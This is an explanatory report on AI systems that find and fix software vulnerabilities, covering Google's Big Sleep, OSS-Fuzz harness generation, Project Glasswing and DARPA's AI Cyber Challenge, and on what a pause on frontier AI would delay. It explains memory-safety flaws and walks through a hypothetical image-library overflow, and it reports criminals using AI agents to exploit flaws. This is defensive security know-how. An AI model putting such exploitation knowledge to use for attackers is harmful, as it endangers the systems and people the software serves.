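# AI that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, and how much protection a pause on frontier AI would delay

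## The argument, and the steps from a flaw to a protected computer

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider make the program do something its owner did not allow, such as hand over private files or run the outsider's code. For decades people found vulnerabilities by reading code and running automated tests on it. AI systems now find them too, in widely used software that experts had searched for years, and can draft the repairs. The best-known results come from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to one of these, Claude Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) reports that the model's discoveries include a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating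 system and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a set of tools for handling video and sound.

Some of the people who build frontier models want to build them more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to catch up. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" (quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). One objection to any such plan, from computer security, is that slowing frontier AI leaves critical software exposed for longer, because the models that would find its flaws and help to fix them arrive later.

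To reach that conclusion the argument needs six premises:

1. AI finds vulnerabilities that people miss.
2. Somebody fixes the vulnerabilities that AI finds.
3. The fixes reach the computers that run the software.
4. Better models than today's would do markedly more of this work.
5. A pause on frontier AI would stop those gains for as long as it lasted.
6. Nothing else would make up the loss: not heavier use of existing models, not more human effort, not an equal delay for attackers.

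A pause means halting the training or the release of more capable models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that these are different. The models that people already have stay in use during a pause, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) stresses.

Most of the premises are matters of degree. Suppose a new model finds twice as many vulnerabilities, but the people who repair the software can only fix as many as before. Computers in use then get little safer, except that the repairers can pick the worst vulnerabilities from a longer list, so a pause that delays the model would delay little protection. If repairs do keep up, every month of delay leaves computers less safe than they would have been.

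### Who makes the argument

Nobody seems to have published all six premises together, so this list is pieced together from partial statements. Most of those statements cover only briefly the steps between finding flaws and being safe from them.

The closest thing to the full argument is a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, *La paradoja de frenar la IA* ("the paradox of slowing AI"), from the week of Amodei's essay. The columnist lists finding vulnerabilities, along with scientific research and medical diagnosis, among the things that better models can do, and adds (in translation) that "if we delay the technology, we also delay some of those benefits". The columnist also writes that an AI that can exploit a vulnerability can discover it before an attacker does. In the United States, the Washington Free Beacon responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's demand that OpenAI, Anthropic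 and Meta stop development with *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which presented helping Americans "stay ahead in identifying and fixing vulnerabilities" as the alternative.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the strongest tools, the longer they stay vulnerable. It also argues that defenders who have those tools have an edge, because they can remove a flaw for good while an attacker can only exploit it. R Street was arguing against tiered access, in which a developer or a government lets selected organisations use a model first. Tiered access keeps an existing model from a particular hospital, whereas a training pause delays a model that does not exist yet, so any estimate of the protection delayed depends on a forecast of what that model would have found.

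R Street also cites evidence that counts against the case for urgency. To show that attackers already have good tools, it points to tests by Aisle, a start-up that repairs vulnerabilities. Aisle tested eight cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and all eight detected the best-known FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found. But defenders can download those models too, and if they are nearly as good as stronger models, waiting for the stronger ones delays less protection. The test was easy, though, because Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and knowing where to look in a whole operating system is a large part of the work.

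Aisle's chief operating officer, Jaya Baloo, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026). She compares access restrictions with the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders, and she sees a risk of "slowing defenders more effectively than adversaries". Her company has a commercial interest in whether access is restricted, and her argument is again about access to models rather than a halt in developing them. Orrell's *Stop the AI Pause*, on R Street's site, does oppose a halt, on the broad ground that good actors will need AI to block bad ones.

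An older form of the argument dates from April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. *Halt and Catch Fire* (Yiga, 2023) collected security companies' reactions. Andrew Robinson of the firm 6clicks doubted that defenders who paused for six months would be ready for "the impending onslaught", by which he meant AI-written phishing emails and malware. He wanted software to detect them. Three years later, the emphasis has moved to repairing the code itself. This is a stronger argument if the repairs happen, because a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who attacks next.

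Much of the disagreement about the last premise, that nothing offsets the loss, concerns rival countries. Daniel Castro, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, told a panel that America's adversaries will have the technology within months whatever the United States does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). A Canadian member of Parliament similarly asked whether Canada would lack the tools to defend itself if Russia or China stayed outside a treaty, according to openparliament.ca. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, however, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they make part of their progress by following American models closely.

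Some prominent opponents of a slowdown do not use the security argument, at least in their reported statements. TechRadar reports that President Trump cites the American lead over China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the country to go "as fast as we can", and in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* he talks about prosperity.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and shared code

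An exploit is what an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability, such as a specially made file or a program that sends one. A vulnerability can exist in a program for decades before anyone writes an exploit for it. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the program's maintainers (the people who look after its code) have not yet issued a fix, usually because they do not know about the flaw.

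A disclosed vulnerability normally gets a public identifier, a CVE, from a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The identifier lets a hospital in one country and a software company in another confirm that they mean the same flaw. Having a CVE doesn't mean that a flaw has a fix, and developers fix many flaws without requesting one.

Many of the most dangerous vulnerabilities are memory errors. A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. In C and C++, the older languages behind most operating systems, browsers and media tools, the programmer must keep the program inside the blocks it has asked for, and the language does not check. If the program writes 300 bytes into a block of 200, the last 100 overwrite whatever is stored next to it. This usually crashes the program, but the overwritten bytes may determine which instructions run next, and an attacker who can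 choose those bytes can take control. A related error is using a block after giving it back, when it may already hold other data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust have rules that prevent both errors, so translating old code into such a language is another way to protect computers, besides fixing flaws one at a time.

Software is called critical when its failure or capture would do serious harm far beyond its owner. Examples include the programs that run power plants, water works, hospitals and banks, and the operating systems and network tools underneath them. Programmers build this software partly from libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs such as opening an image or encrypting a connection. Many of the most popular libraries are open source, so anyone may read, copy and use them free of charge. A good library therefore spreads to thousands of unrelated products,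 and a flaw in the library is a flaw in all of them. Other shared components spread in the same way. For example, Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter, say that 70% of websites use the open-source language PHP.

The people who maintain such code can be few and unpaid. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities to improve their security slowly unless government steps in, because they lack money, urgency and expertise. Like other defenders, they also have a long-standing disadvantage, because they must secure everything they own while an attacker needs to succeed only once (CNAS, *Tipping the Scales*, 2025).

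### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A hypothetical C library opens image files. Each file begins with the picture's width and height in pixels. The library multiplies the two, multiplies again by four because each pixel takes four bytes, and requests that many bytes of memory. It stores the result in a 32-bit number, which cannot go above 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero beyond that.

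An attacker makes a file that gives its width as 65,536 and its height as 16,385. The true size is 4,295,229,440 bytes, but the 32-bit result is 262,144, which is room for exactly one row of pixels. The library then starts writing the second row into memory that belongs to something else, and the attacker controls the bytes it writes by choosing the colours in that row.

Getting from there to a safe computer takes six steps: find, verify, report, fix, release, install.

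The first step is to find the careless multiplication. A person or an AI model might find it by reading the code. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, might generate a file that crashes the library.

The next step is to verify that each suspected flaw is real. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, warned that a model told to find bugs will report them "whether the code has any or not", according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. The best evidence is a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, which in this case is the file with the absurd dimensions. Cloudflare also has a second AI agent, running on a different model, try to disprove each finding. If the flaw is in a shared library, Cloudflare checks whether an outsider can reach it in each program that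 depends on the library. For example, a photo site that rejects pictures more than 10,000 pixels wide is safe from this file, but the file could trigger the flaw in a messaging app that opens whatever it receives.

The finder now reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. By the custom of coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes nothing until a fix is out or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. The maintainers triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding what to do about it. Baloo, who wants wide access to the models, concedes that vulnerability reports are already overwhelming open-source maintainers.

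The fix might be three lines of code that do the calculation in a 64-bit number and reject any image over a set size. The maintainers still have to check that legitimate large images, such as satellite photographs, open correctly and that the same mistake doesn't appear elsewhere in the library.

After the fix is released, each product that contains its own copy of the library still has to be updated. These may include a browser, a phone system and a hospital's scan viewer, and each maker has to take in the new version, test it and send out an update. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, quoted by Ezra and Zhang, says AI makes it easier to turn that comparison into an exploit.

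The last step is to install the update. A phone may do this overnight. The hospital may want to test the new viewer on a spare machine first, then install it at a time when nobody needs a scan. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024, as Lawfare notes. One commentator in CyberScoop writes that the real difficulty is making sure that patches work and getting them onto important systems without breaking anything.

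### Why hardening counts only at the last step

Hardening means reducing the number of usable vulnerabilities in software that people run. Suppose 1,000 computers use the image library. All 1,000 are open to attack before anyone finds the flaw, and they remain so after it is found, verified, reported and fixed. On the day the fix is released, they are all still vulnerable, and attackers now know where to look. If the owners of 700 machines install the update within a month, those 700 are hardened, but the other 300 are probably in more danger than they were at the start. The harm from a pause therefore depends on how many installed fixes it delays and by how long.

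Stragglers have already been attacked. Ezra and Zhang describe an attack that began on 31 August 2026, when one operator used a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws in a print-management server, four days after the flaws were disclosed. The attack compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which the attacker would still have had under a pause on frontier training.

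People who work on this tend to think the later steps are the slow ones. "The challenge is not visibility. It is execution," Vishal Salvi, head of cybersecurity at the IT company Cognizant, said in The New Indian Express' *AI speeds up vulnerability discovery, but enterprises struggle to fix risks*. The National Academies, in the expert consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), see real promise for defenders in finding and repairing flaws. But they expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because attackers' work is easily compressed into fewer, faster steps, while defenders have to check alerts and coordinate people. Some writers, including Lawfare's, conclude that defenders need time more than better tools.

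It is not yet clear whether finding more vulnerabilities leads to fixing more of them. Fewer than 1% of those Mythos discovered had a complete patch by June 2026, according to a Federal News Network article whose author works for a company that hunts for vulnerabilities. The share was bound to be low, because Project Glasswing had begun only about two months earlier and many 90-day deadlines would still have been running. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) reports more encouraging results. Large American technology firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. For companies of that size, finding more flaws did lead to fixing more. A town water utility lacks the staff of a large technology firm, and it still has to install the patches those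 firms release.

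## How an AI system finds a vulnerability, with Google's Big Sleep as the example

Before language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots, which also read and write code), people looked for vulnerabilities mainly through static analysis, fuzzing and reading the code, and they still use all three.

A static analysis tool examines a program's code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. One rule might flag every place where a program multiplies numbers taken from a file and then requests that much memory. This would catch the flaw in the hypothetical image library. It would also flag many harmless multiplications, such as those where another part of the program has already rejected absurd dimensions, and someone has to check each warning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, say this lack of precision is a large part of why fuzzing has spread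 much further than static analysis. A fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, which shows that something is wrong.

A library's functions run only when another program calls them, so before a fuzzer can test a library, somebody usually has to write a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's generated inputs to one of those functions. Many fuzzers then record which lines of code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new lines, and vary those further. The share of lines reached is called coverage. Fuzzing misses any code that no harness calls, and it can miss flaws even in code that it runs constantly. The multiplication in the image library runs for every picture, so the coverage record marks it as reached after one ordinary photograph, but it fails only when a picture's dimensions are extreme.

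Project Zero still does much of its work by reading code. A skilled reader can work out what the programmer intended and notice that the code does something else, which neither kind of tool does well. But a large program has far more code than anyone has time to read closely. One way to narrow the search is variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to a recently fixed one in nearby code. According to Google Project Zero (2024), attackers keep exploiting such variants, and fuzzing isn't catching them.

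### Language models that write harnesses

The more modest use of a language model is to write the harnesses. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects, and in eight years it had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how a language model took over most of the work of extending the service. The model receives a function's source code and examples of code that calls it, then drafts a harness. If the harness doesn't compile, the model receives the error messages and tries again. A short trial run then exposes mistakes in the harness. In one case the harness tried to open data in a database table that didn't exist, and the model added a step to create the table. The fuzzer then runs for a long time, and the model sorts the crashes.

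When Google announced the work in August 2023, the model only drafted and compiled the harnesses. By November 2024 it did all four steps. Its harnesses had by then added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C or C++ projects. In the most extreme case, coverage of a single project rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

The new harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities. That is far fewer than 11,000, but these projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the 26 was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Google thinks the flaw had been there for about two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have found it. OpenSSL published a fix 30 days after the report. Another flaw was in cJSON, in a function that already had a human-written harness, so a different harness could find flaws even in code that fuzzers had covered. People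 still reviewed the crashes before reporting them, and Google suspected that its unreviewed results contained more vulnerabilities.

*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account by the start-up Aisle, which says its AI system discovered twelve further flaws in OpenSSL in the autumn and winter of 2025. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve as high severity. Aisle also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received a 2025 CVE. This is the vendor's own account, though the CVEs and OpenSSL's rating are public.

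### An agent that tests its guesses

The more ambitious approach uses an agent that works more like a human researcher. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Project Zero began building one in mid-2023 and called it Naptime, because it might let the researchers nap while it worked.

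Glazunov and Brand describe the agent's tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and everywhere that other code uses it. The agent can run short Python scripts, which help with exact arithmetic and building complicated inputs. A debugger runs the program on a chosen input and can stop it partway to inspect its memory. The agent reads code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, constructs an input to trigger it, runs the program, and revises the hypothesis if nothing happens. When the agent reports success, a separate controller runs the check again. The researchers had hoped that the model would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but it did this badly, so they started many independent runs instead.

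They tried Naptime on a set of small test programs from Meta, scored from 0 to 1. On the buffer-overflow tests, where the model has to exploit a write past the end of a block of memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and no tools. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 in one run and 1.00 over ten. Twenty attempts without the tools reached only 0.20, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. During a pause, engineers could therefore still improve results by building better tools around existing models.

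The tools helped weaker models much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 over twenty attempts, and the researchers concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use several tools in sequence. Some of the gap between models was due to the instructions. The score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. The problems were also easy in one important respect, because every test program contained a flaw and the input always entered in the same way.

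Other companies have since built similar but bigger systems. Microsoft's MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents, and Microsoft said in May 2026 that the system had helped researchers find 16 previously unknown flaws in Windows networking and login code, according to FOSS Force's *Open source speeds up application development*.

### What a crash proves

A crash is strong evidence that a report is real, because the maintainer can run the same input and see whether the program fails. Naptime strengthens this check with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it should not. Without it, a program may overwrite a few bytes of its own data and keep running with no visible error.

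A crash can still mislead if the fault lies in the harness. In Google's fuzzing work, a crash that seemed to come from the compression library Snappy happened because the harness had freed memory that Snappy was still using. The model identified this correctly. A crash can also be real but trivial. On Meta's harder tests, many of the programs had an easy way to crash that the designers never intended. When Project Zero removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

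The larger limitation is that many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. No program should write outside its own memory, so a tool can detect that error without information about what the program is for. Other flaws break a rule that is specific to one program. For example, a hospital's website might show a patient's records to anyone who has logged in, rather than only to that patient. The website would still run normally, so a person or a model would need information about who was supposed to see the records to recognise the flaw.

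Language models do find some flaws of this kind. In May 2026 Google said it had disrupted a criminal group that was planning a large operation using a zero-day in a system administration tool. A developer had written a mistaken assumption of trust into the code, which let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google found evidence that the criminals had discovered the flaw with a language model, according to WTOP News' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026). In ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*, Google's researchers explain that fuzzers and static analysis look for crashes and similar patterns, whereas a language model can infer what the developer meant and spot where the code contradicts it. They add that the models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

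A logic flaw is easier to confirm when the rule it breaks is written down. The security firm Trail of Bits lists findings from an AI-assisted search of open-source projects, including several in go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted messages that accepted signatures it should have rejected. Published standards define which signatures are valid, so a test can demonstrate the error. A company's permission rules, however, may be unwritten and known only to a few employees. Google's Chrome team tries to address this problem by asking developers to add files to the code that describe which parts of the browser may trust which others. A second "critic" agent, which works separately from the one that found the flaw, reads these files, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

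Findings pile up when there is no easy way to check them. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that an agent system at Google's security firm Mandiant produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. Twelve flaws had received CVEs and another dozen were in disclosure. This doesn't mean most of the rest were false, since flaws in a company's private code often never get a CVE, but people or software still had to sort through them.

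### The SQLite flaw of 2024

By autumn 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Its first real target was SQLite, an open-source database engine built into a great many other programs. A team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had recently found a flaw in SQLite, and the Big Sleep researchers wanted to see if their agent could find a more serious one.

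The Big Sleep team used variant analysis. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with the programmer's description of it. The agent had to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. This was much easier than searching all of SQLite with no starting point.

In the successful run, the agent (using Gemini 1.5 Pro) read a change to the way SQLite plans certain queries and suggested that the code might mishandle some of their conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the code for a built-in substitute and wrote a new query that used it. The query crashed SQLite, though the bug was slightly different from the one the agent was trying to trigger. The agent's explanations had been vague until then,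 but it used the crash to trace the cause and wrote a report that the researchers considered almost ready to send.

The flaw was a memory error. SQLite used the value −1 as a special marker in a field that normally held a column number. One function treated the marker as a position in a list, so it wrote to memory just before the list began. The agent had triggered only a self-check that programmers switch on for testing. The released version of SQLite leaves that check out, and the human researchers worked out that without it the bad write would go ahead and that an attacker could probably exploit it.

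SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it. The flaw had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were exposed.

Fuzzing had missed the flaw, as Google stressed when it announced the find in November 2024, but much of the explanation is mundane. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the feature that contained the flaw, and another harness used an older copy of the code. A third setup would have covered it, but hardly anyone seemed to be running it. The researchers then fuzzed the right version for 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on a single processor core, and found nothing. That was a small effort by the standards of OSS-Fuzz, and they admitted that their fuzzer was badly suited to database queries, most of which it garbles. At the time, they thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

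### Did Big Sleep foil an attack?

In late June 2025, SQLite released a fix for another memory error, CVE-2025-6965. Three weeks later, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered the error and that only attackers had known about it. Google said it had predicted the error's imminent use and "cut it off beforehand". It believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

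A spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, had found signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Joyce (2025), who runs the group, adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, under time pressure. Her description suggests that Big Sleep had a narrow question to answer, as it did in 2024, and that a person could have answered it more slowly.

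The flaw and the fix are public, but Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues consisted of. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to share further technical details. SecurityWeek could not establish what information Big Sleep had received or how Google knew that an attack was coming. It found no reports of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in a real attack, and the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities contained none. This is weak evidence against Google's claim, since the catalogue is incomplete and would not include an attack that never took place, but it does mean that the attack would have been unusual. Google also called the flaw critical, while Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* gives it a score of 7.2 out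 of 10, which the usual scale classes as high rather than critical.

Google may well have had good reasons for secrecy, because publishing the clues could have shown the attackers how it was watching them. But it also sells AI and security services, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Outsiders can confirm only that Big Sleep found a real flaw in important software and that SQLite fixed it. They have to take Google's word that attackers were about to use the flaw. If they were, human intelligence work and Big Sleep share the credit, and it's unclear how much either would have achieved alone.

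"Cut it off" is also an overstatement, because even after the fix was released, the attackers' exploit would presumably still work on any system without it.

### Big Sleep's finds since then

In August 2025 Google published a list of 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, including the video toolkit FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) says the agent found and reproduced the flaws itself and people then verified them. Google gave all 20 a second-level priority for fixing, and their possible impacts ranged from low to high, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*.

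By July 2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google tool that also writes fixes, were checking every change to Chrome's code in scans that ran every 24 hours. In May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical. As with the 2024 SQLite flaw, users didn't have to install a fix. Google's account gives no figure for Big Sleep alone, in May or for the year.

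The much larger bug counts reported for Chrome come mostly from work other than Big Sleep. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions of the browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and SecurityWeek attributes this to a newer Gemini-based system that searches Chrome's whole codebase. Outside researchers also contributed, and by March they had sent in more reports than in all of 2025. The newer system's best-known find was a flaw more than 13 years old, with a severity score of 9.8. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could use the flaw to make the rest of the browser read private files.

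Google has also compared AI-discovered flaws with others across the industry. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws found by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer. Part of the difference may come from which software people choose to test, since anyone with a limited AI budget would start with software that attackers can reach over a network.

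## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: what fully automatic systems found and fixed

Google chose which of Big Sleep's results to publish, after people had checked them. The AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA competition that led the Big Sleep team to SQLite, was a stricter test. DARPA chose the software, knew where most of the flaws were, and let nobody touch the competing systems while they ran. The systems had to write fixes as well as find the flaws.

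DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's advanced health research agency. Each entrant built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from a semifinal in August 2024. Each finalist received $2 million and had a year to improve its system. The scored final began on 26 June 2025, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), the winning team's report. The systems ran for about 143 hours on rented cloud computers, with almost no internet access except to the commercial language models they were allowed to use. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models.

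Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*, drawing on the code of all seven systems and the organisers' database. They had a stake in the contest, since Zhang and several others belonged to the winning team and some co-authors worked for Kudu Dynamics, which helped run it. However, the other finalists got to review the parts that concerned them.

### The challenges and the scoring

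The organisers copied real open-source projects written in C or Java, such as the network analysis tool Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox, and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model couldn't have memorised the answers during training. In some challenges a system had twelve hours to search a whole project. In others it was given a list of recent code changes and had six hours to find the flaws they introduced. Big Sleep had a similar head start with SQLite.

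Every challenge that counted came with ready-made fuzzing harnesses. To prove a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program fail when it went in through a harness. The proof earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline, because the organisers multiplied them by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

A system could also link a proof to the patch for the same flaw. This earned it half the combined value of the proof and the patch, but it lost that amount if the link or the patch was wrong. Systems earned smaller rewards for correctly distinguishing true static analysis warnings from false ones.

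If a system submits a proof and a patch three hours into a twelve-hour challenge, its points are multiplied by 0.5 + 9/24, or 0.875. It gets 1.75 points for the proof, 5.25 for the patch and 3.5 for the link, for a total of 10.5. A system that only proved the flaw would get 1.75, a sixth as much. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), an episode of the agency's podcast, that patches earned more because many people were already working on automatic discovery and the gap was in developing patches.

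The organisers also reduced each challenge's score for inaccurate submissions. If r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate, they multiplied the score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴. The system loses almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its score at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Systems could therefore make some uncertain submissions with little penalty, but would lose much of their score if they flooded developers with bad reports.

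A patch had to stop every known input that triggered the flaw it targeted, including inputs that rival teams had found. When several good patches covered the same flaws, the organisers credited the smallest set that fixed all of those flaws and counted the rest as inaccurate.

### Atlantis and RoboDuck

The winner, Team Atlanta, brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, combined different techniques, and the team would add any that found something the others missed. On C projects, Atlantis ran several fuzzers side by side and passed useful inputs between them, because different fuzzers do well on different programs. Language models wrote short scripts that generated more inputs, including some meant to get the fuzzers past points where they were stuck.

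When any part of Atlantis found an input that crashed the program, a manager program ran the input again in a copy of the organisers' environment. In the six-hour challenges, it also checked that the input did not crash the older version of the code. It then compared the crash with earlier ones, using the list of functions running at the time, and discarded duplicates before requesting a patch. Atlantis had eight patching agents of different designs, including two ordinary coding agents that anyone could download, and it stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks.

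Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third with an agent-first system called RoboDuck. Language models and a static analysis tool flagged code that looked wrong, and a model estimated how likely each suspected flaw was to be real. Agents with a debugger then tried to construct an input that reached the suspicious code, and then one that made it fail. Theori (2025) says RoboDuck was the only entry that could find a flaw and prove it without fuzzing, though it also ran fuzzers. RoboDuck could submit a patch for a flaw it had never managed to trigger, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes, and only if its patches for proven flaws had been succeeding.

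RoboDuck's approach worked especially well on Java, where it earned more points for proofs than any other system. Java programs often expect complex input, such as a spreadsheet with particular contents, which random changes to a file rarely produce.

### Why Team Atlanta won

The table uses Kim and colleagues' counts of proven flaws and Zhang and colleagues' figures for patches and spending.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Accurate patches | Spending |
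|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner but finished sixth because it earned hardly any points for patches. It may have written more patches than it got credit for, since its system had a bug in the part that submitted them.

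Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system shows no activity after the third phase and Theori's shows none after the fourth, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end and gained most of its lead in the later phases. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then exhausted its resources and crashed. Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. Its low patch accuracy came from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably because its parallel agents did not check for duplicates well enough.

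Zhang and colleagues later ran much simpler tools on the same planted flaws to see how hard the challenges were. An ordinary fuzzing set-up found 34 of the 63. Two simple patching agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, were given inputs that triggered the flaws and correctly fixed 36 between them. A system that just applied such tools reliably throughout the contest would have ranked in the top three. These were laboratory conditions, though, and the fuzzers ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw.

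Language models helped the finalists find 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzers missed. Some could be reached only with correctly compressed data or text that matched a complicated pattern. A model can read the code that processes such input and write a script to generate it. Fifteen of the 22 were in the six-hour challenges, which specified in advance what code had changed.

Many of the failures had little to do with how intelligent the systems were. Building Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which could fill a machine's disk or memory. One flaw crashed its program only when the same input was run a second time, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs of it.

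### How many flaws they found and fixed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. At the award ceremony DARPA said there had been 70 planted flaws, but the contest's administrator later reduced the total to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63. The slides, the winning team's report and the podcast still use 70.

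| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The systems patched 80% of the 54 planted flaws they found, which was 68% of all the planted flaws. DARPA's page mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that were patched. In the semifinal, the systems patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found, or 68%, so discovery improved much more than the ability to patch discovered flaws.

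Newer models probably helped the systems improve between the semifinal and the final, but other things also changed, and the contest was not designed to separate the models' contribution from the rest. According to DARPA (2024), the semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel, and the final used mostly different ones. In the semifinal, the organisers also ran the systems in a much more restrictive environment, and a team could earn points for a patch only if its own system had found the flaw. The finalists then had a year and $2 million each to improve their systems.

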